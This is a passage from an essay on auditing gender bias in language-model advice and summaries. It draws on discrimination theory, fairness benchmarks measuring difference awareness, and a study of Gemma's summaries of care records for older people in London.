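They also consider the opposing reading, that the models predict real preferences. An adviser who knows nothing about a client still has to decide what to mention first. If women tend to value flexibility more and men tend to value pay more, an adviser who takes this into account will suit more clients than one who doesn't. A client with no interest in leave can skip the paragraph about it.

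This would be statistical discrimination, which the economists Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow analysed in the early 1970s. The decision-maker uses a group's average to fill in what they don't know about an individual, without disliking the group. In 1957 Gary Becker had described taste-based discrimination, in which an employer dislikes dealing with a group, such as women, and accepts a cost to avoid them, for example by hiring a less productive man. It is unclear whether a model can have tastes of its own, but it can reproduce those of the people who wrote its training texts or rated its answers.

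The two kinds respond differently to information. In Phelps's model, the decision-maker estimates

r × what the individual shows + (1 − r) × group average,

where r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how reliable the individual information is. Suppose women rate the importance of parental leave at 7 out of 10 on average and men at 5. For users who have said nothing, r is 0 and the estimates are 7 and 5. If a user says that leave matters 3 out of 10 and r is 0.9, the estimate is 3.4 for a woman and 3.2 for a man. The gap has shrunk from 2 points to 0.2.

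A model that sensibly predicts preferences should therefore give men and women nearly the same advice once they have stated their priorities. If the gap stays as large, prediction can't justify it. An auditor could test this by adding a sentence about priorities to half of the matched pairs. Born and colleagues' requests didn't include priorities, so their results don't show whether prediction could justify the gap.

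When users haven't said what they want, the defence depends on how well gender predicts it. Suppose leave is a high priority for 60% of women and 40% of men. Giving everyone the same advice suits half of them, while stressing leave only to women suits 60%. But the second policy steers 40% of the women towards something they don't much want and tells the 40% of men who do want leave little about it. Asking users what matters to them would be better than either policy, so the defence is weak wherever the model can ask.

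Born and colleagues also object that preferences depend partly on workplace norms, expected childcare duties and how much different arrangements harm a career. They cite research in which men's and women's preferences for family-friendly terms became more alike when people saw the long-term cost in pay. A model that learns from past choices may repeat choices that people would have changed had they known more. It may also narrow what users think of asking for.

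A model can give the advice about leave to both women and men, which makes the response a few lines longer. This answers a possible defence of the models, that a chatbot can't reform the labour market and that a woman who wants leave is worse off if the chatbot doesn't mention it.

Giving users different advice is much less open to dispute when they state their own reasons for it. If Anna writes that she is expecting a child, advice on parental leave responds to what she said, and Thomas should get the same advice if he writes the same. If she writes that pay matters most and the model still puts leave first, it has ignored her own statement, which is much better evidence of her priorities than her name.

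### Three accounts of the wrong, applied to one case

Suppose a model advises Anna and Thomas to ask for the same salary, but gives Anna three paragraphs on negotiating parental leave and Thomas one sentence. Philosophers disagree about what makes discrimination wrong, and their accounts lead to different verdicts on this case.

Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Private Discrimination* that treating people differently because of their group is wrong because of the harm it causes, not in itself. A given loss counts for more if the person is badly off or deserves better. A single act may do almost no harm, but many similar acts can together shut someone out of opportunities. He also gives defenders of personalised advice some support by denying that it is always better to judge people by their individual traits. Someone who judges those traits badly may treat people worse than someone who relies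 on group membership.

On this account, whether the different treatment is wrong depends on what happens next. Anna is worse off if she gives up salary for leave she didn't need, or if the employer concludes that she is less committed. If she wanted the leave and gets it, she is better off, and Thomas may be the one who loses because it never occurred to him to ask. The central case in *Harmless discrimination* (2015) is a problem for this view, because discrimination can apparently be wrong even when it hurts nobody. An employer who rejects a woman for her sex the day before the company collapses has not harmed her, but most people would still say he wronged her.

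A second account is based on respect. People often complain that discrimination fails to treat them as individuals. Eidelson (2013), in *Treating People as Individuals*, bases this requirement on autonomy, a person's capacity to run her own life, and does not take it to forbid all generalising. An adviser may use averages and still respect Anna as someone who decides for herself what she wants, for example by asking her whether leave matters. Writing three paragraphs that assume she will be the one to stay at home fails to respect her in this way, even if she would have said yes.

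Hellman (2014) argues in *Equal Protection in the Key of Respect* that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people. An act demeans people if it expresses that they are less worthy of concern or respect and comes from someone with the power to put them down. It doesn't matter whether anyone intended this or felt hurt. What an act expresses depends on its setting. Making Black passengers sit at the back of the bus demeaned them, but a school bus rule that puts teenagers at the back doesn't demean teenagers, because society doesn't generally deny them opportunities and they like sitting there.

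The leave advice could resemble either bus, since it may accommodate what many women want or express the idea that a woman's career comes second. Power also matters, and Hellman judges it by what one party can do to the other, such as firing or jailing them. A general chatbot can't refuse Anna the job. The same advice would be easier to call demeaning if her employer's own software gave it to new staff.

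| What makes discrimination wrong | Anna has stated no preferences | Anna has said that pay matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Depends on what she and the employer do; Thomas may be the loser | Harmful if she follows the advice, harmless if she ignores it |
| Disrespect | Wrong if the model assumes what she wants, acceptable if it asks | Wrong whatever the result |
| Demeaning meaning | Wrong only if it expresses that her career matters less, and the adviser has power over her | Such a message is more likely, but the adviser still needs power |

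The philosopher Sophia Moreau doubts that any single feature explains every case and argues for a theory with several. In earlier work that Hellman discusses, Moreau held that discrimination law protects people's freedom to decide how to live without pressure from traits that should not count. This fits the leave advice well, because the model influences what Anna considers without restricting what she may do. On any of these views, the model would do better to give Anna and Thomas the same paragraphs or ask them both what they want.

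### Whether gender can be switched at all

An auditor who uses a matched pair seems to assume that they can change someone's gender and leave everything else as it was. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, argue that this misunderstands what gender is. They discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants but only 35% of female applicants got in. Within departments, women did about as well as men or slightly better, but they had applied more often to departments with many applicants per place.

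A common analysis treats sex and choice of department as separate causes and holds the department fixed to isolate the effect of sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that sex can't be isolated this way, because part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that people see mathematics as a male subject, much as the pope is part of what Catholicism is. Without such facts, sex would be a bodily trait like attached earlobes. Rejecting applicants for their attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but it would lack the special wrong of sex discrimination, because earlobes don't affect how people fare in the rest of life.

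The objection applies to résumés too. If an auditor changes only the name on a résumé that mentions two years at home with a child, a reader may find the break ordinary for Anna and surprising for Thomas, and so may infer different things about them from the same text.

The best reply is that an audit changes a cue, not anyone's gender, and measures how the model's answer changes. That effect is well defined whatever gender is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a researcher could describe a job candidate as a Catholic who rejects papal infallibility and observe how employers decide, but they object to treating the result as the effect of Catholicism without its beliefs.

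This reply keeps the measurement usable but limits what an auditor can conclude from it. A tool whose output stays the same when the name changes may still disadvantage women by penalising career breaks. If the output does change, the auditor needs to know what gender means in that setting before calling the effect wrongful. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also doubt the usual distinction between taste-based and statistical discrimination, because an employer's dislike of women in a job draws on the same social meanings as beliefs about what women are like.

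### When the same answer would be the mistake

In medicine, equal answers for men and women can be wrong. *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models* tested seven models by having them write records of invented patients for 20 diseases. It compared the share of men and women for each disease with the real share, not with an even split. The models passed for prostate cancer and for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy, but five of them were significantly off for 17 or 18 of the 20 diseases. Models can also exaggerate a real difference. Breast cancer mainly affects women, but men get it too, so *Large Language Models for Breast and Cervical Cancers Communication* checked whether models' answers left out male patients.

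Most bias benchmarks can't detect a model that ignores differences between men and women when it should consider them. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 37 bias benchmarks and found that a model could do well on 32 of them by treating all groups alike. Discrim-Eval even counts a model as biased if its advice on whether to go on a date depends on the other person's gender.

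The team built eight tests of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer treats two groups differently in half of the questions and the same in the other half. Four tests are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation or when American law allows an employer to consider religion. The other four depend on value judgments, such as whether an assumption is more harmful when made about one person than about another. The team expects some users to reject its values and advises against averaging the eight results.

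Each test produces two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first 1,000 questions in which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness shows whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should:

contextual awareness = A ÷ (A + W),

where A is the number of those correct answers and W is the number of times the model picks a group in the other 1,000 questions, where it should treat both alike. A model with 600 correct answers and 200 needless distinctions scores 0.60 for difference awareness and 0.75 for contextual awareness (600 ÷ 800). Guessing gives about 0.33 on both. A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 for difference awareness, although it would look perfectly fair on many older benchmarks.

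Wang and colleagues tested ten models from the Llama 3.1, Mistral, Gemma 2, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 families in late 2024. Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o did best on BBQ and Discrim-Eval, scoring between 0.95 and 1, where 1 is ideal. On the new tests, they rarely scored above 0.75. Models with better general knowledge had higher contextual awareness but not higher difference awareness, so making models more capable won't necessarily solve the problem.

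When the team used four different instructions to tell three of the larger models to be unbiased, difference awareness fell in nearly every case, most of all on the questions about values. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither gender was. One of the instructions came from Tamkin and colleagues, who had used it to remove most of the gaps in Discrim-Eval. Instructions to pay more attention to group differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, because the models then also made distinctions where they shouldn't.

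This is good evidence that a model can look fair by ignoring differences it should recognise. It is weaker evidence about gender in particular, because the scores combine gender with race, religion and other groups, and none of the tests covers medicine. The questions are also less varied than a reader would expect from their number. The legal test, for example, has 66 scenarios, each in about 15 wordings.

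### When different wording hides a need

Other models treat men and women differently when they should not. In *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, Rickman (2025) used four models to summarise social workers' descriptions of 617 older people in London. The models were Llama 3 and Gemma, from 2024, and BART and T5, from 2019. Each description had a male and a female version with the same needs. Each model summarised every version at six length limits, which produced 29,616 summaries in total.

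| Model | Physical health terms, women / men | Mental health terms, women / men | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 | More indirect wording about women |
| Llama 3 | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 | None detected |
| BART | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 | "Emotional" 33 times about women, 6 about men |
| T5 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 | "Happy" 346 times about women, 472 about men |

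Only Gemma's differences in health terms are statistically significant. It used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men. It also described men's needs more directly, using "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and "complex" 167 times for men and 105 for women. In one pair of summaries, it said the man had a "complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", and that the woman, whose record was the same, was independent "despite her limitations". In another, it named the man's delirium, chest infection and Covid but called them "health complications" for the woman.

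The models rarely invented diagnoses. A search for 54 medical terms found only 18 cases in all the summaries, so the difference comes mainly from what Gemma left out about women.

Councils allocate care by need, so a bleak summary may get someone help sooner than a cheerful one. Gemma's summaries were more negative about men, which an auditor using an automatic measure of tone could easily mistake for bias against them. Rickman did not test whether care workers decide differently after reading the summaries, so the harm to women is likely but unproven.

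The evidence on wording is fairly strong. The test of health terms counts every word as separate evidence, but each record produced six summaries per version, so its p-values are probably too low. However, the analysis of individual words accounted for differences between records, and about 400 invented case notes gave similar results. The finding of no gender bias in Llama 3 is unusual, since *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a 2025 review, reports gender bias in 15 of the 16 studies that looked for it. Llama 3 had also written the gender-swapped versions, though Rickman kept only pairs with matching sentence and word counts.

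Rickman left out records that mentioned domestic violence or sex-specific treatment such as a mastectomy, because changing the pronouns would have changed the situation. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection is strongest in such cases. Matched pairs can't test these cases, even though a poor summary could do serious harm in them.

### Four questions to ask of a gap

The auditor should ask whether gender is relevant to the particular answer, not to the general subject. Gender is relevant to the normal range for haemoglobin but not to whether an accountant deserves an interview. Sex matters in much of medicine, but a patient's sex is no reason to leave a chest infection out of a summary.

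One test is whether the user supplied the reason for the different treatment. A user who mentions a pregnancy gives the model a reason to discuss leave, but a user who only signs as Anna does not. If the model gives the same advice to a man who mentions that his partner is pregnant, it is responding to the situation rather than to a stereotype.

*Is one group worse off?* The answer depends on what people use the output for, as the care summaries show. In the worked audit, men lose interviews. Gender is irrelevant to that decision and the applicants gave no reason to consider it, so the gap is hard to defend even if it is small. Both Anna and Thomas may lose from the leave advice, because the model steers her towards taking leave and gives him too little information about it.

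*Would the user accept the reason if told?* Most patients would accept that a blood test has different normal ranges for men and women, but few women would accept "I suggested $5,000 less because you are a woman". Where the model judges someone other than the user, as in hiring or care, the test is whether that person would accept the reason. Users can rarely raise the matter because, as Born and colleagues point out, they never see what the model would have told someone of the other gender. A model could help by stating its assumption and asking whether it is right.

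Different treatment can be unfair even if the person receiving it accepts it. A woman who has always heard that childcare is her responsibility may find extra paragraphs on parental leave in a model's answer natural, and still earn less because she followed the advice.
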